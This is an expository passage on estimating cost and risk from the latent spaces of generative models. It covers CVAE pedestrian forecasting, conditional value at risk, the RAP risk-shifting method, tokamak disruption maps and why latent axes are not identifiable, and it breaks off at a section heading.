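# Reading cost and risk from the latent spaces of generative models

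## Latent spaces, cost and risk

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples to produce new things of the same kind, such as images, sentences, or the paths that people and vehicles may take over the next few seconds. Many of these models produce each output from a short list of numbers $z$, called the latent vector or latent code. The set of all such vectors is the model's latent space. A path of fifty positions takes a hundred numbers to write down, but its latent code may have only two, or sixteen.

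Researchers in robotics and machine learning have tried to estimate danger from latent codes, such as how close a predicted path comes to a collision or how likely a robot is to fail from its current state. If these estimates are reliable, a robot can act on them before anything goes wrong, and an engineer can find the region of the latent space that corresponds to accidents. Two-dimensional latent spaces are the easiest to inspect because they can be plotted directly. Many models use far more dimensions, though, and a pattern that is clear in a two-dimensional space may not appear in one with five hundred.

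### A pedestrian's past and her possible futures

A car is travelling at a steady speed along a straight road, and a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. If she walks quickly, she will be clear of the lane when the car arrives, but if she walks slowly, she will be in front of it. Her last two seconds of movement are the past, $x$, and her next five seconds are the future, $y$. No single predicted path serves the car well, because the average of the quick and slow paces is one she may never choose. In *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction*, Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues (2020) give a starker example in which two pedestrians walking towards each other can pass on the left or on the right, and the average of those two outcomes is a collision.

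The conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), the subject of their tutorial, models a distribution of futures given the past. Its encoder, a neural network, takes $x$ and returns a probability distribution over codes, $p(z\mid x)$, often a Gaussian with its own mean and variance in each coordinate. Its decoder, also a neural network, takes $x$ and a code $z$ drawn from that distribution and returns a future path, $y = g(z, x)$. (Strictly, the decoder defines a distribution $p(y\mid x,z)$ over paths, and $g$ gives its central path.) For the same past $x$, the decoder may return the quick crossing for one draw of $z$ and the slow crossing for another, so the difference between the two futures comes entirely from $z$.

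Training aims to make the recorded futures probable. The probability of a recorded path is an average over codes,

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)\,dz,$$

and nearly all codes contribute almost nothing to it, because they decode to some other path. Engineers therefore add a second encoder, $q(z\mid x,y)$, which takes the recorded future as well as the past and proposes codes likely to have produced it. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral turns it into an average over those proposals. Taking the logarithm and applying Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) then gives the evidence lower bound, which is the quantity that training maximises:

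$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,y)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The expectation measures how well the decoder reproduces the recorded path from a code proposed with knowledge of that path. Raising it makes $z$ encode whatever distinguishes one future from another, such as walking pace. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the distribution of proposed codes departs from $p(z\mid x)$, which depends only on the past. It has to stay small because $y$ is unknown on the road, so the second encoder can't be used and $z$ is drawn from $p(z\mid x)$. Without this penalty, training could give each recorded path its own code that $p(z\mid x)$ almost never produces, leaving the decoder untrained on the codes that $p(z\mid x)$ does produce.

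*Implicit Latent Variable Model for Scene-Consistent Motion Forecasting* (Casas et al., 2020) multiplies the divergence by a weight $\beta$ to adjust the balance between the two terms. If the divergence falls to zero, the proposal no longer depends on the recorded future, so $z$ carries no information about the path and the decoder returns much the same path for every code. Practitioners call this failure posterior collapse. The objective does not include collisions, so any ordering by danger in the latent space of an ordinary CVAE is a by-product of fitting paths.

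In a latent world model, $z$ describes the state of the world at one moment, and the model predicts how that state changes with an agent's actions. For the car, an encoder would turn the current camera frame $o_t$ into a code $z_t=\mathrm{enc}(o_t)$ that has to describe the pedestrian, the lane and the car itself. A predictor would then return the next code after an action such as braking, $\hat z_{t+1}=\mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t)$. An early example, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), uses a recurrent network to predict a distribution over the next code from the current code, the action and a memory of earlier steps. Its codes had 32 numbers for a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, according to the survey *World Models* (2026); in the later Dreamer models, the state combines a deterministic memory with a randomly drawn part. Some world models are trained without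 a decoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains only an encoder and a predictor, with codes of 192 numbers, and plans by searching for actions whose predicted final code is close to the code of a goal image. A decoder fitted afterwards turned predicted codes into pictures that kept the overall scene but lost some finer detail, such as the angle of a robot arm's tip.

### Cost and the cost map

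A cost $J(y)$ is a number that measures how bad one outcome $y$ is. Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022), in *RAP*, whose forecaster shifts its pedestrian predictions towards the dangerous ones, use a cost based on time to collision. At each moment along a path they extend the current velocities of car and pedestrian in straight lines, and work out the time $t_c$ until the two come closest and the distance $d_c$ between them at that point. The cost of the moment is

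$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{t_c^2}{2\lambda_t}-\frac{d_c^2}{2\lambda_d}\right),$$

where $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_d$ set the scales of time and distance, and $J(y)$ is the average along the path. The value approaches 1 when the two are about to meet and 0 when their closest approach is remote in time or in space. If they are already moving apart, the formula uses their present distance and a time of zero. A designer more concerned with injuries than with near misses might take impact speed as the cost, and would get different numbers from the same paths.

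The decoder carries a cost back to the latent space. For a fixed context $x$, the cost map is

$$C(z)=J\big(g(z,x)\big).$$

A cost map assigns each code the cost of the path it decodes to. In the scene above, codes for the slow crossing have a high cost and codes for the quick crossing have a low one. If the car starts somewhat closer, it passes before the slow walker reaches the lane, but the quick walker steps in front of it, so the costs are reversed. A cost map therefore applies to only one scene and one plan for the car, and a rule such as "large values of the first coordinate are dangerous" may fail in the next scene. The map also scores the decoded path, which may differ from what the pedestrian does. For example, if the decoder never produces a pedestrian who stumbles, the map doesn't include the cost of a stumble.

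### Risk as a property of a distribution

Before the pedestrian steps out, the car faces many possible costs, each with some probability. A risk measure reduces that distribution to one number. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) interprets this number as the deposit that an imaginary certification agency would require from the robot's owner to cover the costs of operation. An agency that asked only for the average cost would be neutral towards risk, which suits self-driving cars badly, since few passengers would accept a car that only avoids crashes on average. Asking for the worst possible cost would be too cautious because, as Majumdar and Pavone remark, a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

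Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the two. It is the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, and the risk level $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, fixes that share at $1-\sigma$. Writing $C$ for the random cost that results from drawing $z$ and evaluating the cost map, the definition that Nishimura and colleagues use is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\sigma(C)=\inf_{t\in\mathbb{R}}\left\{t+\frac{1}{1-\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-t)\big]\right\}.$$

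Suppose ten equally likely paths have costs of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 on some scale of damage. Their mean is 3.2. At level 0.8, CVaR is the mean cost of the worst fifth of the paths, which are the two with costs of 8 and 10, so it is 9. The formula gives the same result. With the threshold $t$ at 5, only two costs exceed it, by 3 and 5, so the expected excess is 0.8. Dividing by 0.2 gives 4, and adding the threshold gives 9. Any threshold from 5 to 8 gives this minimum, while thresholds of 3 and 10 both give 10. At level 0 CVaR is the mean, and as the level approaches 1 it approaches the largest cost.

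The threshold at which the tail begins, here 5, is itself a risk measure, called the value at risk. It does not depend on how large the costs in the tail are. If the cost of 10 were 1,000 instead, the value at risk would still be 5, but CVaR would rise to 504.

Authors differ on what "level" means. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the share of outcomes in the tail, so the worked case has level 0.2 and smaller levels are more cautious. In this report, levels near 1 are the most cautious.

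CVaR is also the largest average cost possible when the outcomes are reweighted within limits. At level 0.8, each path's probability can rise at most fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, so the average is largest when the two costliest paths have probability 0.5 each. An ordinary average under a shifted distribution can therefore equal a risk under the original one, which means a forecaster can express risk by shifting its distribution over codes, as RAP does.

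A single latent code therefore has a cost but no risk. Two pedestrians may have latent distributions with the same mean but different spreads, and the wider distribution may include codes for collisions that the narrower one does not. The risk level is a setting that the user chooses, not a measurement of the scene. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 changes only how the car weighs a pedestrian's possible futures.

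### Three claims about a latent code

Discussions of latent spaces often conflate three claims about a quantity such as cost: that it can be recovered from $z$, that a simple rule can recover it, and that the model's output depends on it.

Recoverability concerns information. In a CVAE the cost of a decoded path is recoverable by construction, since anyone who has $z$, $x$ and the decoder can compute $J(g(z,x))$. Recoverability has to be tested for the cost of what really happens, or when a world model has no decoder. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to predict the quantity from latent vectors while the main model stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between representation and property, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that an arbitrarily powerful probe would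 measure exactly that. But powerful probes can also memorise. Belinkov describes a check in which Hewitt and Liang retrained the same probe on randomised labels. Linear probes tended to do much worse on those labels, while nonlinear probes often did nearly as well, so part of the nonlinear probes' accuracy may come from their own capacity.

A simple rule usually means a linear one, $C \approx w\cdot z+b$, under which cost rises steadily along one latent direction. An engineer can plot that direction or move a code along it, which is harder with a complicated function of 192 coordinates. But a code can contain information that a linear rule doesn't fully recover. Maes and colleagues probed codes from a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block. Predictions of the block's angle had a correlation with the true values of 0.90 for a linear probe and 0.99 for a small neural network. For PLDM,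 an earlier model they used for comparison, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.97, so its codes held most of the information about the angle, but the linear probe missed a good deal of it.

Accurate prediction does not show whether the output causally depends on the quantity. Suppose the first two coordinates of $z$ rise and fall together in every recorded scene, but the decoder uses only the first. A probe could put all its weight on the second coordinate and predict cost almost perfectly, yet changing that coordinate alone would not change the decoded path.

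Trained networks behave in this way too. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that linear probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded their target, but interventions along the directions they found failed. In a toy transformer, this happened even with exhaustive data. Interventions mostly worked when the probes were fitted with a penalty on large weights, provided that the experimenters chose the size of the penalty by testing interventions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. A probe could read the count from certain final-layer activations, although replacing them no longer affected the answer. Replacing activations in middle layers flipped the answer, although a probe recovered little from them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) relates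 such cases to Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. The levels, from lowest to highest, are association, the effect of a deliberate change, and what would have happened in one particular instance.

Six kinds of evidence bear on these claims, each in its own way:

- A cost map gives the cost of every code on a grid, and can show whether cost follows a simple rule in the scene and region that the grid covers.
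- A projection flattens real codes onto a page and can suggest that safe and unsafe cases lie apart, though points that overlap on the page may be far from each other in the full space.
- A separation test measures whether the codes of safe and unsafe cases form distinguishable distributions, which is evidence that $z$ carries information about the label.
- A probe that predicts well on fresh cases establishes that the quantity is recoverable, and by a simple rule if the probe itself is simple.
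- An intervention changes a code on purpose and records what the model then produces, which tests dependence directly for the changes and scenes tried.
- Closed-loop use lets the readout steer a system, and shows whether acting on it reduces harm under the test conditions, even where nobody has established why it works.

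## Cost maps of two-dimensional latent spaces

The supplement to RAP contains a plot of a two-dimensional latent space for one traffic scene, combining a cost map with the distributions over codes that the forecaster uses at different risk levels. As the risk level rises, the mean of the distribution moves towards higher-cost codes and its spread shrinks. Whether this means that risk has a direction in latent space, traced by the moving mean, depends on how Nishimura and colleagues obtained the movement.

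### How RAP shifts a forecast

RAP addresses a shortage of samples. A car that wants the CVaR at level 0.95 needs to know the costs of the worst twentieth of futures, and ten samples from an ordinary forecaster include none of those about 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$). Drawing thousands of samples would solve the problem, but a moving car has little time for that. The method that Nishimura and colleagues presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in December 2022 therefore makes dangerous futures common in the forecast, by just enough that the ordinary average of their costs equals the original CVaR. The procedure has four steps:

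1. Train an ordinary CVAE on recorded paths. The objective at this stage contains neither a cost nor a risk level.
2. Freeze the decoder $g$ and the encoder that gives $p(z\mid x)$.
3. For a past $x$ and a risk level $\sigma$, draw many codes from $p(z\mid x)$, decode them, compute the cost of each path, and estimate the CVaR from those costs. This estimate is the target.
4. Train a second encoder, which takes $x$ and $\sigma$ and returns a new distribution $q(z\mid x,\sigma)$, so that the mean cost of its decoded samples equals the target while $q$ stays as close as possible to $p(z\mid x)$.

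In symbols, the second encoder should solve

$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,\sigma)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[J(g(z,x))\big]=\mathrm{CVaR}_\sigma(C),$$

where the CVaR on the right comes from the original forecasts. The KL term is there because many distributions have the required mean cost, including some that would fill the forecast with bizarre paths. The new distribution is a Gaussian with its own mean and variance in each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. In practice, training replaces the equality with a penalty for missing the target, which treats overestimates and underestimates differently, and adds the KL divergence to it. The second stage needs a lot of memory because every update requires many decoded samples. In the instructions to their code, Nishimura and colleagues suggest drawing fewer samples from the second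 encoder if the graphics processor runs out, while keeping enough samples from the original forecasts for an accurate target.

The ten paths from the earlier example, whose CVaR at level 0.8 was 9, illustrate the kind of distribution this produces. Giving each of the two highest-cost paths a probability of one half yields a mean cost of 9, with a KL divergence of $\ln 5\approx 1.61$ from the original distribution. The closest distribution with the same mean has a divergence of about 1.37. It gives the path with cost 10 a probability of about 0.69 and the path with cost 8 about 0.22, and divides the remaining 0.08 or so among the other eight. A shifted forecast of this kind has the right average cost, but its probabilities are not those of the worst fifth of futures, and they do not predict how often a dangerous path will occur.

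Nishimura and colleagues tested the forecasts in a simulated crossing with a planner, the program that chooses the car's motion. With ordinary forecasts, the time-to-collision cost was 0.44 when the planner minimised the mean cost and 0.37 when it estimated the tail risk itself. With shifted forecasts, whose mean already equals the risk, the cost was 0.34. The lowest cost in the comparison was 0.23, so some avoidable danger remained even with the shifted forecasts.

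With plenty of samples, the advantage over tail estimation is small, 0.37 against 0.34. The advantage is larger with a single sample, where ordinary forecasts give 0.46 and shifted ones give 0.34. This makes sense because one sample has no tail, so a planner that estimates CVaR from it is using one ordinary cost and should do about as well as a planner that ignores risk.

The method is less accurate at risk levels near 1, which Nishimura and colleagues list among its limitations. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of complex real traffic scenes, the shifted forecasts underestimated the risk by 0.22 at level 1. One reason to expect this is that the CVaR at level 1 is the largest possible cost, and the average cost of the samples can equal it only if practically every sample has that cost. A Gaussian with any spread will usually include some lower-cost paths, and the KL term penalizes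 the extreme concentration that would remove them.

### Two crossings with opposite dangers

In the simulation, a car drives at constant speed along a straight road while a pedestrian walks in a straight line from a random position in a random direction. Each pedestrian favours either a slow or a fast pace, and may switch to the other at each step. The distribution of distances that pedestrians cover in 4.5 seconds therefore has two peaks. The forecaster receives the pedestrian's past motion with simulated sensor noise, so it can't determine the pace or direction exactly, and its ordinary forecasts partly merge the two peaks.

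Two scenes from this simulation differ only in where the pedestrian starts. In the first, walking fast is dangerous. In the second, she starts a few metres further across, and walking slowly is dangerous. Moving the car produced the same kind of reversal in the earlier example. At risk level 1, the shifted forecasts are almost all fast walkers in the first scene and almost all slow walkers in the second.

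RAP can do this because its second encoder takes the pedestrian's past as an input, so it can move the distribution one way in one scene and the other way in the next. A fixed latent direction can't, because it is the same in every scene. Suppose that one latent coordinate $u$ encodes pace in the same way in both scenes, and that cost is $u$ in the first scene and $-u$ in the second. Within each scene, $u$ predicts cost perfectly. But an engineer who pools equal numbers of codes from both and fits a straight line gets a slope of zero, and may conclude that the latent space contains no information about cost. If the data contain three scenes of the first kind for every one of the second, the slope is 0.5, and the fitted rule ranks the paths backwards in a quarter of the scenes.

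An engineer could avoid the problem by reading out the distance between car and pedestrian at their closest approach, which is dangerous when small in either scene, whatever the pace. But the code $z$ of a CVAE describes what is uncertain about the pedestrian's future given her past, and it may contain nothing about the car's position. In that case, the distance cannot be computed from $z$ alone.

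### What moved in the latent plot

The plot in the supplement comes from this simulation, where codes have two dimensions. Its two ingredients differ a good deal as evidence. The distributions come from the second encoder, which was trained to reach a higher mean cost at higher risk levels. It would have moved towards high-cost codes however the decoder had arranged them, as long as gradient descent could find them, so the mean's movement towards higher cost is a sign that the optimisation worked.

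Even the route that the mean takes is partly arbitrary. Nishimura and colleagues show that the solution is unique only if the decoder preserves volume, and nothing about an ordinary neural network ensures that it does. The restriction to Gaussians adds another ambiguity. If two equally costly regions lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the original mean, a single Gaussian can move to either one at the same KL divergence, and which one it moves to may depend on the random numbers used at the start of training.

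The cost map underneath can more reasonably be called a discovery. The decoder was trained only on recorded paths and then frozen, so nothing in its training rewarded grouping dangerous paths. If the codes for collisions form one connected region with cost falling off around it, then ordinary forecast training is enough to arrange the pedestrian's possible futures so that their cost is easy to read.

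An orderly cost map would be unsurprising in this simulation. A decoder and the time-to-collision cost are both continuous functions, so neighbouring codes must have similar costs at some scale. The simulated futures of one pedestrian also differ mostly in how far she walks and somewhat in her heading. Two latent coordinates are enough to represent both factors, and with the car's motion fixed, cost depends on little else. Pedestrians on a real street may stop, turn back or follow someone else, and the simulated map is weak evidence about how orderly a map of their futures would be.

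The plot also covers only one scene. Maps of both reversed crossings on the same axes would show whether the decoder uses the plane consistently, with pace in the same place and only the costs exchanged. Maps of a few hundred scenes would let an engineer measure how much the direction of increasing cost varies. There is no such map for the Waymo model, whose codes have 16 dimensions, and a two-dimensional map would have to hold fourteen of them fixed. An outsider can't easily draw one, because the dataset's licence prevented Nishimura and colleagues from releasing the trained weights. They mention interpretable directions of cost in the latent space as a hope for future work, and the plot doesn't support a much stronger claim.

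### A linear cost worked by hand

Even where cost does follow a simple rule, the movement of the second encoder's mean need not point in the direction in which cost rises fastest. A case that does not come from the RAP paper, and that is simple enough to solve exactly, shows why. Suppose the cost map is linear, $C(z)=a\cdot z$, so that cost rises fastest along $a$, and the original latent distribution is a Gaussian $N(\mu,\Sigma)$. The cost is then Gaussian too, with mean $a\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $s=\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}$. Its CVaR is

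$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\sigma(C)=a\cdot\mu+\kappa_\sigma s,\qquad \kappa_\sigma=\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\sigma)\big)}{1-\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor $\kappa_\sigma$ is about 0.80 at level 0.5 and 2.06 at level 0.95.

The next step is to find the distribution closest to $p$ whose mean cost has this value. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint gives a general answer for any cost map, which is to reweight the original density exponentially by cost:

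$$q(z)\ \propto\ p(z)\,e^{\lambda C(z)}.$$

With a linear cost and a Gaussian $p$, completing the square in the exponent turns this into $N(\mu+\lambda\Sigma a,\ \Sigma)$. The shift raises the mean cost by $\lambda a^\top\Sigma a=\lambda s^2$. This has to equal $\kappa_\sigma s$, so $\lambda=\kappa_\sigma/s$, and the mean moves by

$$\Delta\mu=\kappa_\sigma\,\frac{\Sigma a}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}}.$$

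The mean therefore moves along $\Sigma a$ rather than $a$. These directions are the same only if $a$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which is always true when the original distribution has the same spread in every direction.

Suppose $a=(1,1)$, so a unit step along either axis raises the cost equally, and let the first coordinate have variance 1 and the second 0.25. Then $\Sigma a=(1,\,0.25)$ and $s=\sqrt{1.25}\approx 1.12$. At level 0.95 the mean moves by about $(1.85,\,0.46)$, which is 14 degrees from the first axis, while cost rises fastest at 45 degrees. Someone who draws an arrow along this movement would conclude that the first coordinate matters four times as much as the second, although the cost formula treats them equally.

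A step of about $(1.15,\,1.15)$, straight up the cost gradient, would also have reached the target by raising the mean cost by the same 2.31, but with a KL divergence of 3.32 instead of 2.13. The second coordinate varies little in the ordinary forecasts, so changing it makes a path much less typical than changing the first by the same amount. The optimiser therefore raises the cost mostly by changing the first coordinate, which already varies a lot.

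If the cost is linear, multiplying the movement by $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects the error. This divides 1.85 by 1 and 0.46 by 0.25, which gives a vector along $(1,1)$. In a CVAE, though, $\Sigma$ is part of $p(z\mid x)$ and changes with the pedestrian's past. A forecaster with the same cost gradient in every scene could show a different direction of movement in each one because the uncertainty has a different shape.

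### Why the spread might shrink

When the cost map is linear, changing the risk level shifts the distribution without changing its shape, so the covariance stays at $\Sigma$. In the RAP plot the spread shrinks, so either the cost map is curved or something in the training narrows the distribution.

Curvature is the more obvious candidate. If the cost is quadratic, with a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, the same exponential reweighting changes the inverse covariance from $\Sigma^{-1}$ to $\Sigma^{-1}-\lambda H$, provided the result is positive definite. In one dimension, with an original variance of 1 and $\lambda=1$, a cost that curves downwards with second derivative $-1$ halves the variance, and one that curves upwards with second derivative 0.5 doubles it. The distribution should therefore narrow near a peak, where cost levels off, and widen further out, where cost is still rising at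 an increasing rate.

The time-to-collision cost has both kinds of region. It can't exceed 1, so it has to level off somewhere, and it falls towards 0 when the two road users miss each other by a wide margin. The upper limit alone restricts the forecasts at high risk levels. For the mean cost to be 0.95, at most a tenth of the samples can have costs of 0.5 or less. The distribution must then fit almost entirely inside the high-cost region, and whether it has to shrink depends on how large that region is.

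Training can produce the same effect without any curvature. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the target $r$ and an average $\bar C$ over $n$ independent samples from the second encoder. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar C-r)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}_q[C]-r\big)^2+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_q(C)}{n}.$$

The second term pushes the encoder to make its costs less variable, even if their mean is already correct. For a linear cost $C=z$ and an original distribution $N(0,1)$, adding $w$ times this penalty to the KL divergence gives a best variance of $1/(1+2w/n)$, which is half the original variance when $w$ is half the number of samples $n$. An asymmetric penalty like RAP's would change the size of this effect, but probably still reduce the variance. The effect is stronger with fewer samples, which limited memory encourages.

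In two dimensions, an engineer can tell these explanations apart with little computation. The engineer evaluates the frozen decoder on a 100 by 100 grid of codes, computes the reweighted density $p(z)e^{\lambda C(z)}$ at each point, and chooses $\lambda$ so that the mean cost meets the target. If the second encoder's Gaussian is about as wide as this exact solution, the shape of the cost map accounts for the shrinkage. If it is clearly narrower, the training or the restriction to a Gaussian has contributed. The grid also shows the direction of increasing cost, so the second encoder isn't needed to read the map.

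### A plasma map trained on disruptions

A designer who wants a readable map can also design the latent space to represent danger from the start. Fusion researchers have done this for the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The danger is a disruption, in which operators rapidly lose control of the plasma and its heat and electromagnetic energy strike the surrounding vessel. Many conditions lead to disruptions, and physicists do not fully understand them. Poels, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Plasma State Monitoring and Disruption Characterization using Multimodal VAEs*, collected data from 1,629 runs, or discharges, of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. They trained a variational autoencoder on 1,300 of these and kept the rest for validation and testing. They restricted the latent space to two dimensions so that they could see all of it at once.

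The model takes 20 signals, such as the plasma current and density, in windows of 5 milliseconds. For each window, the encoder moves the code a step from its previous position, so a discharge becomes a path across the plane. A decoder turns each position back into physical quantities. The prior distribution has eight separate peaks, one in the centre and seven around it, which encourages the model to sort the plasma's behaviour into regimes.

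Another small network takes only the two latent coordinates and returns a disruption risk between 0 and 1. Poels and colleagues supervised it with labels based on the time of the disruption. In a discharge that ended normally, the label is 0 throughout. In a discharge that disrupted, it is 0 until one second before the disruption, rises linearly to 1 at 0.15 seconds before, and stays there. They trained the encoder, decoder and risk network together on one combined loss, so the labels influenced where the encoder put each plasma state and encouraged safe and dangerous regions to form in the TCV plane. This influence is the main difference from RAP's cost map, whose decoder had never received a cost.

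The labels do not include how often plasmas in a given condition go on to disrupt, but this can be checked afterwards. For each place in the plane, Poels and colleagues computed the share of time slices there that came from discharges that eventually disrupted. They rescaled the network's output with an S-shaped function fitted to these rates (Platt scaling) and measured the average remaining gap. It was about 3 percent for the discharges used to build the latent space and about 7 percent for new ones. The second figure is more persuasive because the researchers deliberately chose test discharges that differed from the training set.

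A small gap does not show that a map is useful, however, because a network that returned the overall disruption rate for every code would also match observed rates well on average, without distinguishing one code from another. The TCV estimates do vary across the plane, but unevenly. One region contains almost no discharges that end in disruption, the rest has rates of about one half and upwards, and few places have values between 1/16 and 1/2. The map is therefore better at separating a safe region from a region of varying danger than at grading mild risks.

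The rates also depend on which discharges are in the dataset. Disruptions ended 70.4 percent of them, and Poels and colleagues warn that this does not reflect normal operation of the machine. If only 20 percent of discharges disrupted, and disrupting and normal discharges otherwise behaved as they do in the dataset, a place on the map with an observed rate of 50 percent would have a rate of about 10 percent.

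The comparison closest to a warning threshold uses a different quantity, the number of disruptions per second of plasma time spent in a region. Poels and colleagues calculated it by dividing the density of the last positions of disrupting discharges, recorded at most 5 milliseconds before the end, by the density of all positions. There were virtually no disruptions up to a risk estimate of about 0.45, and above that their frequency rose roughly exponentially. A discharge in the lower range may still disrupt later, but its plasma has to move into a more dangerous part of the plane first.

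Two features of the study weaken the case for a natural safety limit at 0.45. Few places have estimates between 1/16 and 1/2, so almost any limit in that range would separate the data about as well. The result is also close to what the model was trained to produce. Every plasma state from the last 0.15 seconds before a disruption had a label of 1, and training moved such states towards high estimates. Finding few of them at low estimates confirms that the training succeeded, but mostly on the training data itself, which most of the study's evaluations include.

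Information left out of training provides better evidence that the plane reflects real physics. Poels and colleagues took about 200 disrupting discharges from three kinds of experiment, each with its own typical cause of disruption. At the start of the steady phase, they all lay together in a low-risk region. Just before the disruption, they had separated by experiment type onto different peaks, although the model was never given those types as labels. The decoded quantities at those peaks were sensible. For example, the decoder returned a high Greenwald fraction, which is the plasma density relative to a known operational limit, where the density-limit experiments ended. The peaks also largely separated two standard modes of plasma confinement, which were also unlabelled.

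High-risk and low-risk regions are scattered across this plane, so no single direction tracks risk. An especially safe zone surrounds one of the outer peaks, and leaving it leads to different kinds of disruption depending on the direction. The risk network could learn this pattern because its inputs are sines and cosines of the two coordinates, which make rapid changes in risk easier to represent. A linear rule would miss much of the pattern, even though a person can see it in the plot.

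Some of the map's clarity is due to selection. Poels and colleagues tried different label timings, numbers of peaks and network sizes, and set the weights of the loss terms by hand. They then chose a model by looking at the latent spaces, with clear separation by disruption risk as one of three criteria. They acknowledge that a quantitative measure of latent space quality would be better. Selection is less of a problem for the calibration on new discharges than for the map's appearance, because nobody can select for calibration by eye. The journal version of their paper appeared in *Nuclear Fusion* in September 2025.

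Poels and colleagues describe the two-dimensional code as one of the main bottlenecks of their model, which captures slow changes between regimes but not the fast events just before a disruption. A companion study of JET, a larger tokamak, gives some idea of how much information is lost with only two dimensions. In *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET*, Bürli, Pau and colleagues (2025) also trained a two-dimensional latent space with disruption labels, but theirs were based on experts' judgements of when a plasma began to go wrong. They compared an encoder that takes only the current plasma state with one that also takes a sequence of earlier states. Reconstructions from the two coordinates accounted for 72 percent of the variance in the original measurements with the first encoder and 68 percent with the second, so roughly 30 percent was lost.

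The same two coordinates gave mixed results as an alarm. With the encoder that used only the current state, the alarm missed 2.4 percent of disruptions but had a false alarm rate of 55.7 percent. Including the history reduced false alarms to 23.3 percent but raised missed disruptions to 9.5 percent. Adding a conventional detector for locked modes, a magnetic instability that often precedes disruptions, eliminated the misses. Bürli and colleagues also found that more than half of the false alarms in the version with history occurred within 0.2 seconds of another labelled instability, so many of them were responses to real instabilities that did not end in a disruption. They used only two dimensions for transparency, and think a larger latent space would probably have improved the scores.

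## What mathematics says about latent axes and dimension

Poels and colleagues could look at their whole plasma map at once, but an engineer can't do that with more than two latent coordinates. The natural substitute is to pick a coordinate, a direction or a plane and look for danger there. Several mathematical results limit what such an inspection can establish, however good the trained model is.

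### Why an axis has no meaning by itself

Suppose that a pedestrian forecaster has two latent coordinates with a standard normal prior, so that they are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In this model the first coordinate happens to control pace and the second controls heading. Now rotate every code by 45 degrees, $z'=Rz$. The standard normal density depends only on the distance from the centre, so $z'$ has the same distribution as $z$. A new decoder that first undoes the rotation,

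$$g'(z',x)=g(R^\top z',x),$$

returns for $z'$ exactly the path that the old decoder returned for $z$. The two models produce every path with the same probability, and no amount of recorded data can favour one over the other. In the new model, though, pace is $(z'_1+z'_2)/\sqrt2$, and raising the first coordinate alone changes pace and heading together.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the distribution of its outputs determines its parameters. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses the rotation argument to show that a model with a spherical Gaussian prior is not identifiable. It proves the same for any prior that does not depend on an additional observed variable.

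Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved how severe the ambiguity can be. Suppose there are at least two latent coordinates and the prior density is a product of one density per coordinate. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ of the latent space onto itself such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while $\partial f_i/\partial z_j\neq 0$ almost everywhere for every $i$ and $j$. Changing any old coordinate therefore changes all the new ones. The prior need not be Gaussian. If the coordinates are uniform, for example, one can convert each to a standard normal variable through its cumulative distribution, rotate, and convert back. A method that learns only from outputs can't determine whether $z$ or $f(z)$ produced them, so in at least one of these cases its coordinates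 will be mixtures of the true ones.

The theorem does not rule out learning from labels, and an engineer who can compute costs has labels. A linear probe still works after a rotation $z'=Rz$, because if $C=w\cdot z$ then $C=(Rw)\cdot z'$. Other maps can make it fail, such as one that turns each code about the centre by 180 degrees times its distance from the centre. Each ring of codes only rotates, so the standard normal distribution is unchanged. But if the cost was originally the first coordinate, then along the positive half of the new first axis it is −1 at distance 1, 2 at distance 2 and −3 at distance 3. The original and transformed models fit the recorded paths equally well, but a linear probe works perfectly in the original and badly in the transformed one.

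So if cost is nearly linear in the codes of a trained model, the explanation has to include the network and its training, which probably favour decoders that don't twist the space like this. Locatello and colleagues allow for such preferences, which they call inductive biases. In the longer version of their study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they add that the biases have to suit the data as well as restrict the model. Their experiments gave little reason to rely on these biases. They trained more than 12,000 models with ten latent coordinates on seven image datasets, using six methods intended to give each factor of variation its own coordinate. The random seed and the strength of regularisation seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. An engineer who finds that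 the third coordinate tracks danger should therefore expect to check again after retraining.

### Fixing the axes with an extra observation

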